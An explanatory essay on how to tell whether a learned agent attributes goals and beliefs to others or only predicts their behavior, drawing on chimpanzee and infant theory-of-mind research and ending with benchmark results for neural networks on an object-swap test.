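# Telling behavior prediction apart from goal and belief attribution in learned agents

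## Predicting an agent and attributing goals and beliefs to it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as wants and beliefs, to oneself and others. Psychologists have looked for it in chimpanzees since the 1970s and in children since the 1980s, and machine-learning researchers now look for it in artificial systems. A system that learns to play against other agents, work with them or watch them often forms an internal representation of them. This representation may include goals and beliefs that the system attributes to the agents, or only regularities in how they act. The system's behavior can look the same in either case.

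The observer is the learned system whose representation is in question, and the target is the agent it predicts or responds to. Behavior prediction means mapping what the observer has seen to what the target will do, with no claim about why. Goal attribution means representing what the target is trying to bring about separately from its movements. Belief attribution means representing what the target takes to be true, as something that may be false.

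In machine learning, a policy gives the probability of each action an agent might take in each situation. Reward is a number the agent receives as it acts, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more of it. In many experiments, the target's "goal" is the outcome that carries the reward. Under partial observability, the agent sees only part of the world and has to act on an estimate of the rest. A neural network passes its input through layers of numerical units, and the values of those units are its activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains to read a variable, such as an object's position, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it.

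### The chimpanzee and the three philosophers

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have one. They define an individual as having a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and others. They call it a "theory" because nobody can observe these states directly and because the system of inferences yields predictions about what other organisms will do.

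Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched short videotapes of a human actor in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, or outside the bars with a box in the way, and in one tape the box was full of cement blocks. The trainer froze the last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the cement-block tape.

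Premack and Woodruff proposed that Sarah attributed both a purpose to the actor (he wants the bananas) and knowledge (he knows how to get them). They took two rival accounts seriously. The associationist account is that Sarah knew similar sequences from her own life and picked the photograph that completed the sequence. The empathy account is that she put herself in the actor's place and picked what she would have done. Premack and Woodruff described empathy as a theory of mind restricted to purpose, since it involves no inference about what the actor knows. They conceded that they could not decide between the accounts from this first experiment.

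The philosophers Daniel Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman replied in the same journal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), all three worried that evidence that the chimpanzee attributes mental states would be impossible to separate from evidence about her own. If she and the actor see the situation the same way, she can predict what he will do from her own view of it. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) gives the example of A, who knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees B searching for food. A can expect B to look in the basket because the chocolate is there, without considering B's beliefs. Testing for attribution of knowledge or perception does little to solve this problem, because one can only know or see what is actually so. Intentions have a similar limitation, since two competitors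 will often share one. Beliefs are more useful for such a test because they can be false, so the actor's belief can differ from what the chimpanzee knows.

The false-belief test therefore changes the world without the target seeing, so that the target's belief and the facts predict different actions. In the version the encyclopedia credits to Dennett's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), chimpanzees watch an experimenter leave the key to a banana locker in Box A. A second person moves the key to Box B while the experimenter is away. A chimpanzee that attributes beliefs should expect the experimenter to go to Box A. In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on the same reasoning. In its best-known later version, a character called Sally returns for a chocolate that Anne has moved. Four-year-olds tend to pass and younger children tend to fail.

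The three philosophers agreed less than the usual account suggests. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, wanted experiments in which someone turns a key while the actor is not looking, or sneaks a box away behind a screen. He argued that such cases count as evidence if Sarah would need a very complicated inference to predict the actor from behavior alone, but only a simple one if she attributes beliefs. He did not think the actor's false belief would settle the question by itself.

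He also rejected a theory of mind restricted to purpose. Sarah can't predict what the actor will do from what he wants unless she also attributes to him some view of his situation. An observer that seems to attribute only a goal must therefore also be assuming what the target believes, and the obvious source for that assumption is the observer's own picture of the world.

### Three kinds of observer

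The behavior-only observer predicts actions directly from history. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind* (2005), describes a version that the psychologists Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk proposed for chimpanzees. This observer stores behaviors and regularities abstracted from them, represents the statistical relations among these, and uses them to compute how likely each future action is. A network that learns the probability of the next action given the past fits this description well. The simplest regularity is a behavior rule, which links observable facts about the target and its situation directly to its next action, but regularities can also be quite abstract.

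The goal-only observer infers what the target is after and assumes that the target knows the facts. Its inference is an application of Bayes' rule, which *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) gives as

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{action}) \propto P(\text{action} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal}).$$

The first factor on the right comes from working out how an agent with that goal would plan. The better an action serves the goal, the more likely it is. This method is called inverse planning because it infers a goal from actions instead of choosing actions to reach a goal. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, suggested that very young children are observers of this kind, and that a two-year-old predicts what someone will do from what that person wants and what the child itself believes about the world.

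The goal-and-belief observer infers both. The standard formal model is the Bayesian theory of mind of the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. Following the general form in *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019), with the target's mental state split into a belief $b$ and a goal or desire $g$, the rule for actions $a$ in an environment $e$ is

$$P(b, g \mid a, e) \propto P(a \mid b, g, e)\,P(b, g \mid e).$$

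The probability of a belief and desire given the target's actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given that belief and desire, times the pair's prior probability (its probability before the target acted). The observer computes this product for every pair, then divides each by the total to get probabilities. The model assumes that the target acts more or less rationally, because otherwise almost any belief and desire could lead to almost any action.

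*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a food-truck experiment that shows why it is useful to infer desires and beliefs together. People and models observe a figure walking across a campus to get lunch. Trucks can park in two spots at opposite corners, and the walker cannot always see both. From a single path, the observer has to estimate how much the walker wants each truck and where the walker thinks each one is. Suppose the walker passes one truck, goes far enough to see the other spot, finds it empty and turns back. The natural reading is that the walker preferred a truck that was not there but had thought it might be. An observer who assumed that the walker knew where every truck was from the start could not reach that conclusion.

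Over a longer sequence the calculation grows. *MMToM-QA* (2024), which tests whether machines can answer questions about people's goals and beliefs in household scenes, breaks it into parts that one can write, with a prior over goals added, as

$$P(g, b^t \mid s^{0:t}, a^{0:t}) \propto P(g)\;\pi(a^t \mid g, b^t)\;P(b^t \mid \hat b^{t-1}, s^t)\prod_{\tau=0}^{t-1}\pi(a^\tau \mid g, \hat b^\tau).$$

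Here $s$ is the state of the world, $\pi$ is the target's policy, and $\hat b$ is the observer's estimate of what the target believed at an earlier step. The two $\pi$ terms measure how well a goal and a series of beliefs account for the latest action and for all the earlier ones. The remaining term measures whether the target could plausibly have formed belief $b^t$, given what it believed a step ago and the state it was in.

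That last term is important. Bennett worried in 1991 that anyone who may adjust beliefs and desires together can explain any behavior. For example, they could say that an animal screamed because it wanted to eat the eagle and thought a scream would make the eagle drop dead. To prevent this, he tied beliefs to the animal's surroundings and held its desires fairly constant over time. The formula imposes both constraints, since it requires beliefs to follow from the situation and uses one goal $g$ for the whole sequence.

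### Two boxes

In the simplest false-belief test, a target watches an experimenter put food in the left box and then leaves. While the target is away, the experimenter moves the food to the right box. The target comes back, and the observer, which has seen everything, predicts where the target will go.

The goal-only observer predicts that the target will go right, because the target wants the food and the food is on the right. The goal-and-belief observer predicts that it will go left. Suppose, for illustration, that a target that wants the food goes nine times in ten to the box where it believes the food is. The goal-only observer then gives "left" a probability of 0.1. The goal-and-belief observer assigns a probability of 0.95 to the target still believing that the food is on the left, and 0.05 to it having found out where the food is. Its probability for "left" is therefore 0.95 × 0.9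 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86.

The observers can also reason from the target's action back to its goal. Suppose that both start 80 percent confident that the target wants the food, and that a target with no interest in food picks a box at random. If the target goes left, the probability that it wants food rises to about 0.87 for the goal-and-belief observer and falls to about 0.44 for the goal-only observer. The goal-only observer treats the target's error about where the food is as evidence that the target isn't hungry, so a mistake about belief leads to a mistake about desire. This example shows why Bennett insists on treating belief and desire together.

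The behavior-only observer's prediction depends on its training data. If the target was always present when the food moved during training, then "it goes where the food is" and "it goes where it last saw the food" fit the data equally well, and the observer could have learned either rule.

| Observer | Prediction if the target was away during the move | Prediction if the target watched the move |
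|---|---|---|
| Behavior-only: "it goes where the food is" | right | right |
| Behavior-only: "it goes where it last saw the food" | left | right |
| Goal-only | right | right |
| Goal-and-belief | left | right |

The rule about where the target last saw the food gives the same answers as the goal-and-belief observer in both columns. The rule can be stated without the mental term "saw" by using only geometry, as "the last place where the food lay with a clear line to it from the target's eyes." So the correct answer, left, does not show that the observer attributed a belief. The observer may have used the last-seen location as a shortcut, a feature of the task that yields the right answer without the ability the task was meant to test. By Bennett's own standard, the rule is even preferable here, because for two boxes and one piece of food it is simpler than a theory of beliefs. Skeptics go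 further and argue that some behavior rule can match any attribution.

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe an observer that falls between the three kinds. It can track what others perceive, know and falsely believe, within limits, without representing those states as such. They argue that this is enough to explain systematic success on many false-belief tasks. The three kinds are therefore better treated as reference points than as a complete list.

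### Whose mind, and whose belief

Whether an observer attributes a mind to a target is a separate question from whether the target has one. Sally is a character in a story and has no beliefs, yet a four-year-old who says she will look in the basket has attributed one to her. Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971) had already made attribution less dependent on the target having a mind, by examining systems whose behavior one can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to them. Many targets in machine-learning experiments are short scripts that move around a grid. An observer that represents such a script as wanting the blue square is attributing a goal to it, whether or not the script has a mind. Conversely, an observer could predict human drivers very accurately from traffic statistics without attributing any goals or beliefs to them, even though the drivers have minds.

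The word "belief" causes a similar confusion, because Bayesian models use it for several kinds of probability. In the two-box example, the observer is certain that the food is on the right, which is its own belief about the world. It also holds a probability of 0.95 that the target believes "the food is on the left". That probability is the observer's belief about the target, while "the food is on the left" is the belief it attributes to the target. In *MMToM-QA* the attributed belief is itself a probability distribution over states of the world, so an observer could be 95 percent confident that the target is 70 percent sure of the left box. A linear probe that recovers the food's location may have found only the observer's own belief about where the food is, which differs from the attributed belief only when the target is wrong or uninformed.

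Five criteria can help tell these observers apart. The observer should represent goals separately from actions, so that a goal has the same representation when the target pursues it by different movements. Its predictions should carry over to agents not seen in training. When a target's belief is false, the observer should predict from that belief, not from the facts. An observer with a richer theory should also handle second-order beliefs (what the target believes about someone's beliefs) as well as first-order ones (what the target believes about the world). Finally, an intervention that changes only the internal variable representing a goal or belief, with the rest of the network held fixed, should change the predicted action to match.

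One well-controlled success on these criteria can be strong evidence that a system attributes mental states, but a failure is much weaker evidence for an absence claim, the claim that a system has no models of minds. Proposals for AI without human models depend on absence claims about domain-restricted systems, which their designers train on only one subject, such as a board game or protein structures, and intend to know nothing of people. Bloom and German point out that three-year-olds also fail a version of the false-belief test that replaces the false belief with an outdated photograph, so their difficulty may have little to do with understanding minds. They also cite an experiment in which two-year-olds, asking for help with a toy on a high shelf, named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had not seen it put there. These children were too young for the standard false-belief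 test but were already adjusting to what someone else knew. A goal-only observer would fail the two-box test every time, even though it has a model of what the target wants.

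## Why behavior alone cannot settle the question

In the two-box test, a rule about where the target last had a clear line to the food gives the same answers as a theory of beliefs. Some psychologists argue that every behavioral test has this flaw, however carefully designed. Daniel Povinelli, Jennifer Vonk and Derek Penn developed this argument, called the "logical problem", against experiments on chimpanzees, but it does not depend on the observer being an animal.

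Their main target was a series of food competitions that the psychologists Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2000 and 2001. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, describes the set-up. A subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee wait on opposite sides of an enclosure with two barriers. An experimenter puts food on the subordinate's side of one barrier, and sometimes comes back to move it behind the other. The subordinate watches and can see whether the dominant's door is open. Then both enter, the subordinate with a head start. Subordinates seemed more likely to get the food if the dominant's door had been closed when the experimenter hid it, or open then but closed when the experimenter moved it. Hare and his colleagues concluded that chimpanzees understand something about what others see and know.

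Povinelli's group had trouble replicating these results. Heyes also points out that a dominant animal who knows where the food is may reach it faster and scare the subordinate off. But the logical problem would remain even if the experiments were flawless.

### The argument and its limit

1. The subordinate can't perceive a mental state. It has to infer "the dominant knows where the food is" from something it can perceive, such as an open door and a face pointing the right way.
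2. To use that inference, it must know that such situations lead to the mental state and that the mental state leads to a certain action.
3. An animal that knows both of these things can also go straight from the situation to the action: if the door was open, the dominant will go for the food.
4. So for every hypothesis on which the animal attributes a mental state, there is another on which it uses only the rule, and the two predict the same behavior.
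5. Therefore no behavior in the test favors attribution over the rule.

Penn and Povinelli (2007), in a paper arguing that there is no evidence of a theory of mind in any nonhuman animal, treat the behavioral rule as the null hypothesis, which researchers must reject before they can claim evidence of attribution. They don't deny that chimpanzees act as if they understood seeing. Povinelli and Vonk had written in 2004 that the popular experiments "cannot add a single bit of evidence" that chimpanzees do understand it.

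The philosopher Elliott Sober, in his book *Ockham's Razors*, compares the two hypotheses as causal chains. Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, sets them out, and they amount to this:

(M) the dominant acts → the subordinate forms a belief about that action → it forms a belief about the dominant's mind → it responds

(B) the dominant acts → the subordinate forms a belief about that action → it responds

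The mindreading chain M and the behavior-reading chain B start at the same point and end at the same point, but M has one more link in between. A researcher who sees only the two ends can't tell whether the extra link is there.

A lookup table is the extreme case. Imagine a table that lists, for every history the observer could encounter, what a goal-and-belief observer would predict. The table would pass every test that the observer passes, though nothing in it stands for a goal or a belief. It would be too large to build for any sizable task. If a target can do one of five things at each step, there are 5²⁰ histories of twenty steps, about 95 trillion, and a few million training episodes would include almost none of them. So a network that predicts well on new histories is not a lookup table, but it might still be using the clear-line rule, which fits in a sentence. The table still shows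 that correct predictions, however many, do not entail attribution. An argument for attribution also needs evidence about how compact the observer is, how it learned, or what is inside it, for example.

Heyes thinks that skeptics have confused a logical problem with an empirical one. No experiment can solve a logical problem, yet the same skeptics propose experiments. She argues that researchers now count any conditional rule about behavior as a rival hypothesis, even without evidence that an animal uses it, and overlook rivals that do have evidence. In one experiment she discusses, adults counted the dots on the walls of a pictured room with a human figure in it. They were slower and less accurate when the figure could see fewer dots than they could, as if they were automatically tracking what it saw. A later experiment replaced the figure with an arrow and found an equally strong effect.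 Since an arrow can't see, the figure had probably just directed attention to one side, as an arrow does. The shortcuts that networks find in false-belief tests are also simple rival explanations with evidence behind them.

### One inner state in place of many links

The psychologist Andrew Whiten offered a reply that does not depend on any single test. Suppose five cues indicate that a target knows where some food is, such as the target hiding the food itself or watching someone else hide it, and four of an observer's responses depend on this, such as not racing for the food and not calling the target over. An observer that learns each pairing of cue and response separately needs 5 × 4 = 20 links. An observer that routes every cue through one inner state, "it knows", needs 5 + 4 = 9. A sixth cue adds four links for the first observer and only one for the second.

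This difference makes the reply testable. If a researcher trains the observer to give one response to a new cue, an observer with the inner state should produce the other three responses without further training. Whiten proposed tests of roughly this kind, in which a new cue must produce the same responses as the familiar ones.

Heyes objects that an animal with only separate links could also pass such a test. She imagines a chimpanzee, Arthur, who already holds back when a dominant rival has hidden food or has watched someone hide it. Arthur now sees the rival watching a third animal glance repeatedly at a spot, and he holds back from that spot too. He may have inferred what the rival knows, or the glancing may look enough like the hiding to trigger the old response. Arthur may also have often seen animals glance at a spot around the time they hid food there, so that seeing one now brings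 the other to mind. Experiments with rats suggest that animals can learn indirectly in this way. To rule out such learning, the researcher would need to know Arthur's whole history.

Even if there is an inner state, its five links from cues and four links to behavior do not determine what it stands for. The philosopher Robert Lurz suggests that a chimpanzee could group its cues under "direct line of gaze", a purely spatial relation between the target's eyes and an object. Putting a hand over a fearful grin, dodging behind a rock and keeping a barrier in front of the food all break that line. A state that stands for the line would have the same nine links as one that stands for knowledge or sight.

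How much this matters depends on what the skeptic demands. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, points out that Penn and Povinelli themselves use a weak definition, on which a mindreader is an animal that produces and uses a variable that carries information about another's cognitive state, meaning that the two reliably vary together. They also accept that an animal is mindreading when it sorts different-looking behaviors into one class and the same cognitive state causes them all. A line-of-gaze variable would often meet that definition, since a chimpanzee usually sees what is in its line of gaze. Andrews notes that under this weak demand, what the variable stands for hardly matters, and good evidence of any such variable would be enough. The strong demand requires that the variable represent a mental state as a mental state.

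### What simplicity can decide

If two hypotheses predict a result equally well, the result can't change the odds between them, so any preference for one has to come from elsewhere. Both sides appeal to simplicity. Povinelli and Vonk say the behavior-only hypothesis (B) is simpler because it leaves out a step. Tomasello and Call say the mental-state hypothesis (M) is simpler because one understanding of seeing covers many experiments, whereas B needs a new rule for each.

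Sober tried to turn the second idea into an experiment. In a study by the psychologist Alicia Melis and her colleagues, chimpanzees could steal food through either a transparent or an opaque tunnel, and they mostly used the opaque one. When they had a choice of a noisy and a quiet trapdoor, they mostly used the quiet one. Sober proposed giving the same animal both tasks close together. A mindreader has one thought, that the competitor might notice, which bears on both. So if $s$ is everything the animal perceives in the situation, the mindreading hypothesis predicts

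$$P(\text{quiet trapdoor} \mid \text{opaque tunnel}, s) > P(\text{quiet trapdoor} \mid s).$$

A behavior-reader has separate habits for tunnels and noise. Once $s$ is fixed, its choice on one task should not help predict its choice on the other, and the two sides of the formula should be equal. In this case, statisticians say that $s$ screens off one choice from the other.

Andrews doubts that the mindreading and behavior-reading hypotheses make different predictions here. A behavior-reader may also have a unifying concept, and she suggests "detection", in the sense in which litmus paper detects acid. A chimpanzee could have learned that it gets food when it isn't detected, and that both hiding and keeping quiet prevent detection. The experiences that teach a mindreader to connect sight and sound would teach a behavior-reader the same connection, so performance on the two tasks would correlate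 for both. The correlation could also arise because an animal that is more alert one afternoon will do better on both tasks.

Her reply creates a problem for the skeptic, because a concept of detection that covers eyes and ears, takes account of barriers, and guides both stealing and silence does everything that "noticing" was supposed to do. Andrews accepts this and concludes that the skeptics were wrong to separate knowledge of behavior from knowledge of minds. In some cases, she argues, knowing the regularities just is knowing about mental states. If so, M doesn't add a link to B, and the two chains differ only in how they describe the same knowledge.

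Halina judges the experiments more favorably. She argues that the logical problem is an old puzzle about science in general, which the philosopher Carl Hempel called the theoretician's dilemma. If a theory's unobservable entities successfully connect one observation to another, a law that connects the observations directly could replace them. Physicists don't give up electrons on these grounds. The same puzzle applies to mindreading, because the better an animal's attributions work, the easier it is to replace them with a rule. This is why a single experiment can't reject the rule, which in her view is not a defect specific to animal research.

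Her alternative is to look at many experiments together, using two methods from John Stuart Mill. The method of difference changes what the target can see and keeps the rest constant. It can never work perfectly, because changing what someone sees always means changing something observable, such as the position of a head or a screen. The method of agreement makes up for this by varying the observable part. A target may fail to see the food because its back is turned, its eyes are closed, or an opaque barrier is in the way. If the chimpanzee responds in the same way each time and the situations have nothing observable in common, the best explanation is that it is tracking the fact that the target can't see the food.

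These methods can also produce negative results. In 1996 Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees were mostly no more likely to beg from people who could see them than from people who couldn't, and through the 1990s most of the field agreed that chimpanzees do not understand seeing. However, the chimpanzees had needed hundreds of training trials just to learn to choose between two people. When Juliane Kaminski and her colleagues tested chimpanzees with one person at a time in 2004, the chimpanzees were more sensitive to whether that person could see them.

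Halina's argument is weakest in requiring that the situations share nothing observable. Lurz would say that a turned back, closed eyes and a barrier all lack a line of gaze, so they do share something observable. Halina answers that experimenters control for shared cues, and that the chimpanzees in the tunnel experiment had to judge what a competitor would be able to see when there was no actual looking to observe. That excludes a rule about where someone is looking now, but not a rule about where a line would be clear, or Andrews's "detection". Her method therefore works well against many concrete cues but much less well against a single abstract relation.

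Halina also has a stronger argument, from the philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers: the behavior-rule account only "predicts" a finding after someone has made it. If so, the two hypotheses may not predict results equally well. Suppose that in a new experiment, a mindreading animal would make a certain choice nine times in ten. Suppose also that the animal might instead have learned any one of ten equally likely rules, only two of which lead to that choice. Before the result is in, the choice has a probability of 0.9 if the animal reads minds and 0.2 if it uses some rule, so observing it favors mindreading by 4.5 to 1. The skeptic can get back to even odds only by picking the right rule afterwards. The argument doesn't work against a skeptic who can say in advance which rule the animal must have learned, and why.

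### What a representation is about

Lurz gives a general method for constructing the skeptic's rival hypothesis, which is to take any hypothesis on which the observer attributes a mental state and replace that state with the observable grounds for attributing it. He also designed an experiment that he thought could tell the original hypothesis apart from a rival constructed this way. Buckner (2014) examines that experiment in detail in *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading*.

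A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake, and the subordinate learns that the dominant takes the yellow ones it can see and leaves the orange ones. The subordinate alone then learns, from toys and other objects but never bananas, that a red transparent screen makes yellow things look orange. In the test, the red screen stands between the dominant and a yellow banana. If the subordinate understands how the banana looks to the dominant, it should take the banana. If it relies on the dominant's line of gaze, it should leave the banana alone, because that line reaches the banana through the screen.

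Buckner applies Lurz's recipe more thoroughly and finds a rule that passes. The subordinate could group "orange thing in plain view" with "yellow thing behind a red screen" as situations in which others act the same way. It could learn to do this from its own inclinations, because a thing that looks orange also seems to offer what orange things offer. No control can rule this out, because an animal can't experience how the screen changes a thing's look without also experiencing how it changes what the thing seems good for.

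Buckner takes this as a sign that the recipe is too powerful. People recognize cows by their looks, their moos and their smell, so a horse disguised well enough as a cow would fool them. That doesn't show that they have concepts only of these cues and none of a cow. Every representation responds most directly to nearby evidence, so any theory of representation has to explain how one can be about something further away. Skeptics about animal mindreading rarely say which theory they accept. Until both sides state their theories, he argues, no experiment will end the dispute, because they disagree about what would count as representing a mental state.

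Buckner's own proposal adapts an idea that the philosopher Fred Dretske published in 1986, that what a representation is about depends on how learning changes it. If an animal picks up new cues and drops unreliable ones, and these changes bring its representation closer to what others see, then the animal represents seeing, even if it still makes mistakes. The animal's needs matter as well. A subordinate chimpanzee has no reason to care about lines of gaze for their own sake, but it gets a beating if the dominant sees it with the food. Buckner admits that this reasoning doesn't always favor the richer reading. Chimpanzees choose stone tools by weight, or perhaps by the effort of lifting them, and because effort matters to them in its own right, their needs don't show that they represent weight. Dretske later gave up this forward-looking kind of theory, though Buckner thinks it can meet the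 objection that worried Dretske.

### The goggles test

In 1998 Heyes proposed a test meant to deprive the observer of any rule about others' behavior. In the version she describes for ravens, each bird meets two screens, one transparent and one opaque, that differ from a distance only in the color of their borders. The bird tries to look through both but never sees another bird react to them. Later it watches a competitor while one of the screens stands between the competitor and the place where someone is hiding food. If the bird treats the competitor behind the transparent screen as having watched, it seems to have used its own experience of seeing to work out what the competitor saw.

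Heyes also describes a more sensitive version. Half of the birds learn a task in which the competitor is more likely to take the remaining food after the transparent screen has been in front of it. The other half learn a task in which the opaque screen has this effect. If the first group learns faster, the birds probably began the task with an expectation about who could see.

Results with animals are mixed. Vonk and Povinelli found no sign of mindreading in a pilot study, but they tested only two or three chimpanzees, with 16 to 24 trials each. Andrews reports that chimpanzees passed a version of the test in 2015, in an experiment by Katja Karg and her colleagues, and that ravens passed one in 2016. The ravens had no visible gaze to follow (*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016). Dogs failed, according to *Dogs do not use their own experience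 with novel barriers to infer others' visual access*.

Andrews had already objected to the goggles test in 2005. An animal behind an opaque screen may learn only that it can't do things there, and it can expect the same of others without any idea of seeing. Penn and Povinelli replied that bumping into things is not enough to explain why someone behind the screen would ignore a begging gesture. For that, they argued, the animal has to grasp that not seeing what is going on is a general condition that affects many kinds of later behavior. Andrews answers that this condition could just as well be called informational as mental. The test is still valuable because it excludes rules that the observer learned by watching others, but it leaves open how to describe what the observer carries over from its own case.

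The test would suit a network that both acts in a simulated room and predicts other agents there. A coin toss before each training run decides which of two frame colors marks the see-through screen and which marks the opaque one. When the network acts from behind the see-through screen, its input still shows the room, but behind the opaque screen its input goes blank. Separately, it learns to predict targets whose view is sometimes blocked by walls and closed doors, but it never meets a target behind a screen. It then takes the two-box test, with the target behind one of the screens while the food moves from left to right. With the probabilities from the earlier example, an observer that attributes beliefs and uses its own experience should assign "left" a probability of about 0.86 for the opaque screen and about 0.1 for the see-through one. If the network doesn't apply its experience of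 the screens to the target, it should assign the same probability for both.

Two controls would help. The researcher could shuffle the frame colors while a second network has its own time behind the screens, so that color is unrelated to whether it can see. Any difference between the screens in that network's predictions must have another source. To address Andrews's objection, the researcher could add a third kind of screen, which lets light through but stops an agent from moving behind it. An observer that has learned only "agents can't do things behind that" should treat this screen like the opaque one, while an observer that tracks sight should treat it like the see-through one. Heyes's comparison of learning speeds is also better controlled with networks, because the two groups can be exact copies of one network. A failure would be harder to interpret, since a network may store what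 it learned from its own actions separately from what it uses to predict.

### What changes when the observer is a network

Much of the dispute about chimpanzees comes from not knowing what they saw before the experiment. A skeptic can always suppose that Arthur saw whatever the rule requires. For a network, researchers can keep every training episode and search them for the pairing that a proposed rule depends on. They can also train a new network without that pairing. The skeptic then has to name a rule that this training could have produced, before seeing the result.

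Researchers can also inspect the inner link in Sober's chain M. Penn and Povinelli's definition requires a variable that varies with the target's cognitive state. When the target is simulated, researchers can record both the variable and that state and measure how well they match. They can also edit the variable and check whether the prediction changes accordingly, which shows whether the network uses it. These tests can show whether twenty separate links or one shared state produce the predictions, a question that Whiten and Heyes could only approach through transfer tests.

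Every activation in a network is a function of its inputs and weights, so some rule from observable cues to predictions always exists, even in a network that attributes beliefs as well as any person does. Looking for a network without such a rule is therefore futile, but researchers can discover how a network computes its rule.

Buckner's question remains after they have done so. Suppose that in training a target sees a thing exactly when it has a clear line to it. One inner variable can then track both equally well, and researchers can't tell by reading or editing the variable whether it represents the clear line or what the target sees. They can separate the two by adding targets with broken sensors, or mirrors that let a target see around corners. If further training makes the same variable track what the targets see even when the clear line differs, Buckner's criterion counts it as representing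 seeing. A skeptic could still say that it represents more complicated geometry, which includes the mirrors and broken sensors. The two sides would then agree on everything the variable responds to and controls, and disagree only about what makes a variable represent a mental state.

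## Whether goals are represented separately from actions

A target that wants the food goes left when the food is in the left box and right when it is in the right box. A target that goes left may want the food there, or it may want a toy lying next to it. So one goal can lead to different movements, and one movement can serve different goals. An observer that represents goals separately from actions should have an internal variable, a goal code, that follows the goal in both situations. Write $c(x)$ for the goal code after the observer has seen $x$, $G(x)$ for the target's goal and $A(x)$ for its action. The criterion then has two parts:

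$$\text{constancy:}\quad G(x)=G(x'),\; A(x)\neq A(x')\;\Rightarrow\; c(x)=c(x')$$

$$\text{contrast:}\quad A(x)=A(x'),\; G(x)\neq G(x')\;\Rightarrow\; c(x)\neq c(x')$$

Neither constancy nor contrast is enough alone, because a variable that never changes satisfies constancy and one that records every detail of a scene satisfies contrast. A variable that represents the movement itself fails both. Two activations in a real network are almost never exactly equal, so in practice constancy means roughly that a linear probe trained on episodes with one kind of movement can still decode the goal in episodes with another. Contrast only makes sense if $x$ includes something besides the current action that bears on the goal, such as the target's earlier choices. If two targets have so far done the same things in the same situations, no observer could tell their goals apart.

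### Toys that swap places

In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward published an experiment that tests both parts at once in infants. An infant watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left with a bear on the right, until the infant lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the toys. In one test event the hand took a new path to the ball, and in the other it took the old path and grasped the bear. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the bear, as *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (2023) recounts. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern.

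Psychologists interpret longer looking as surprise, but infants also look longer at things that are only visually new. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, found in a meta-analysis that each kind of novelty has its own effect. Woodward's design sets the two against each other, because the reach for the bear repeats the familiar path. An infant who had stored only the movement should have looked longer at the new path to the ball. But the measure is relative, so it shows only that the change of toy mattered more to the infants than the change of path, and they may well have stored both.

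The infants might also have linked the ball to whatever touched it, without any idea of a goal. Woodward checked this by showing other infants an inanimate object about the size of an arm touching the toy, and these infants did not show the pattern. But according to *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025), a later experiment by Yuyan Luo and Renée Baillargeon found that infants also attribute goals to unfamiliar, nonhuman objects that move by themselves. Studies that track where infants look before the hand arrives come closer to testing prediction, and their results have been less consistent.

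These findings also allow a more modest reading, in which an infant represents the ball as the outcome of the reaching without representing anybody as wanting it. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this teleological understanding. The swap can't separate this reading from one in which the infant represents somebody as wanting the ball, because the ball stays constant across paths in both. The swap can still test whether infants distinguish goals from movements.

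### The same swap for networks

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts Woodward's experiment and several others from infant research into tests for machines. The observer sees a simple shape move around a grid, viewed from above. In eight familiarization videos, the shape goes to the same one of two objects, and that object stays in roughly the same place. Then the objects swap places. In one test video, the shape goes to the same object as before, in its new place. In the other, it goes to the same place as before, where the other object now is.

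Gandhi and colleagues measured a network's surprise as its largest prediction error on any step of a video. They scored a network as correct on a pair of videos if the trip to the other object produced more surprise than the trip to the usual one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The networks first trained on 28,000 simpler episodes. In some, a shape consistently chose the same one of two objects right next to it. In others, it crossed the grid to a single object. The networks could therefore learn about preferences and journeys separately, but had to combine the two for the test.

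One network predicted the shape's next action and processed each moment of the familiarization videos independently. It got 26.3 percent of the test pairs right. A second network also predicted actions but was recurrent, so it processed the moments in order, and it got 48.3 percent right. A third, also recurrent, predicted the next video frame and got 47.6 percent right.

The lowest score is the most informative. Chance would give about 50 percent, but this network favored the wrong video in nearly three out of four pairs. It had learned to associate each target with a fixed place. Gandhi and colleagues found this surprising because the shapes in the training episodes kept going to the same object wherever it was. The recurrent networks predicted that the shape would go to the closer object in about 70 percent of trials, regardless of which object it had chosen before.

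All three networks borrow from ToMnet, a 2018 network that infers other agents' goals from their past behavior, and keep a separate summary of the target's character. This summary could have represented a goal, but in the network that scored 26.3 percent it represented a location.

| Task (percent of pairs correct) | Action network | Recurrent action network | Recurrent video network | Bayesian model |
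|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual object or usual place, after the swap | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Short path once the obstacle has changed | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Key and barrier: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
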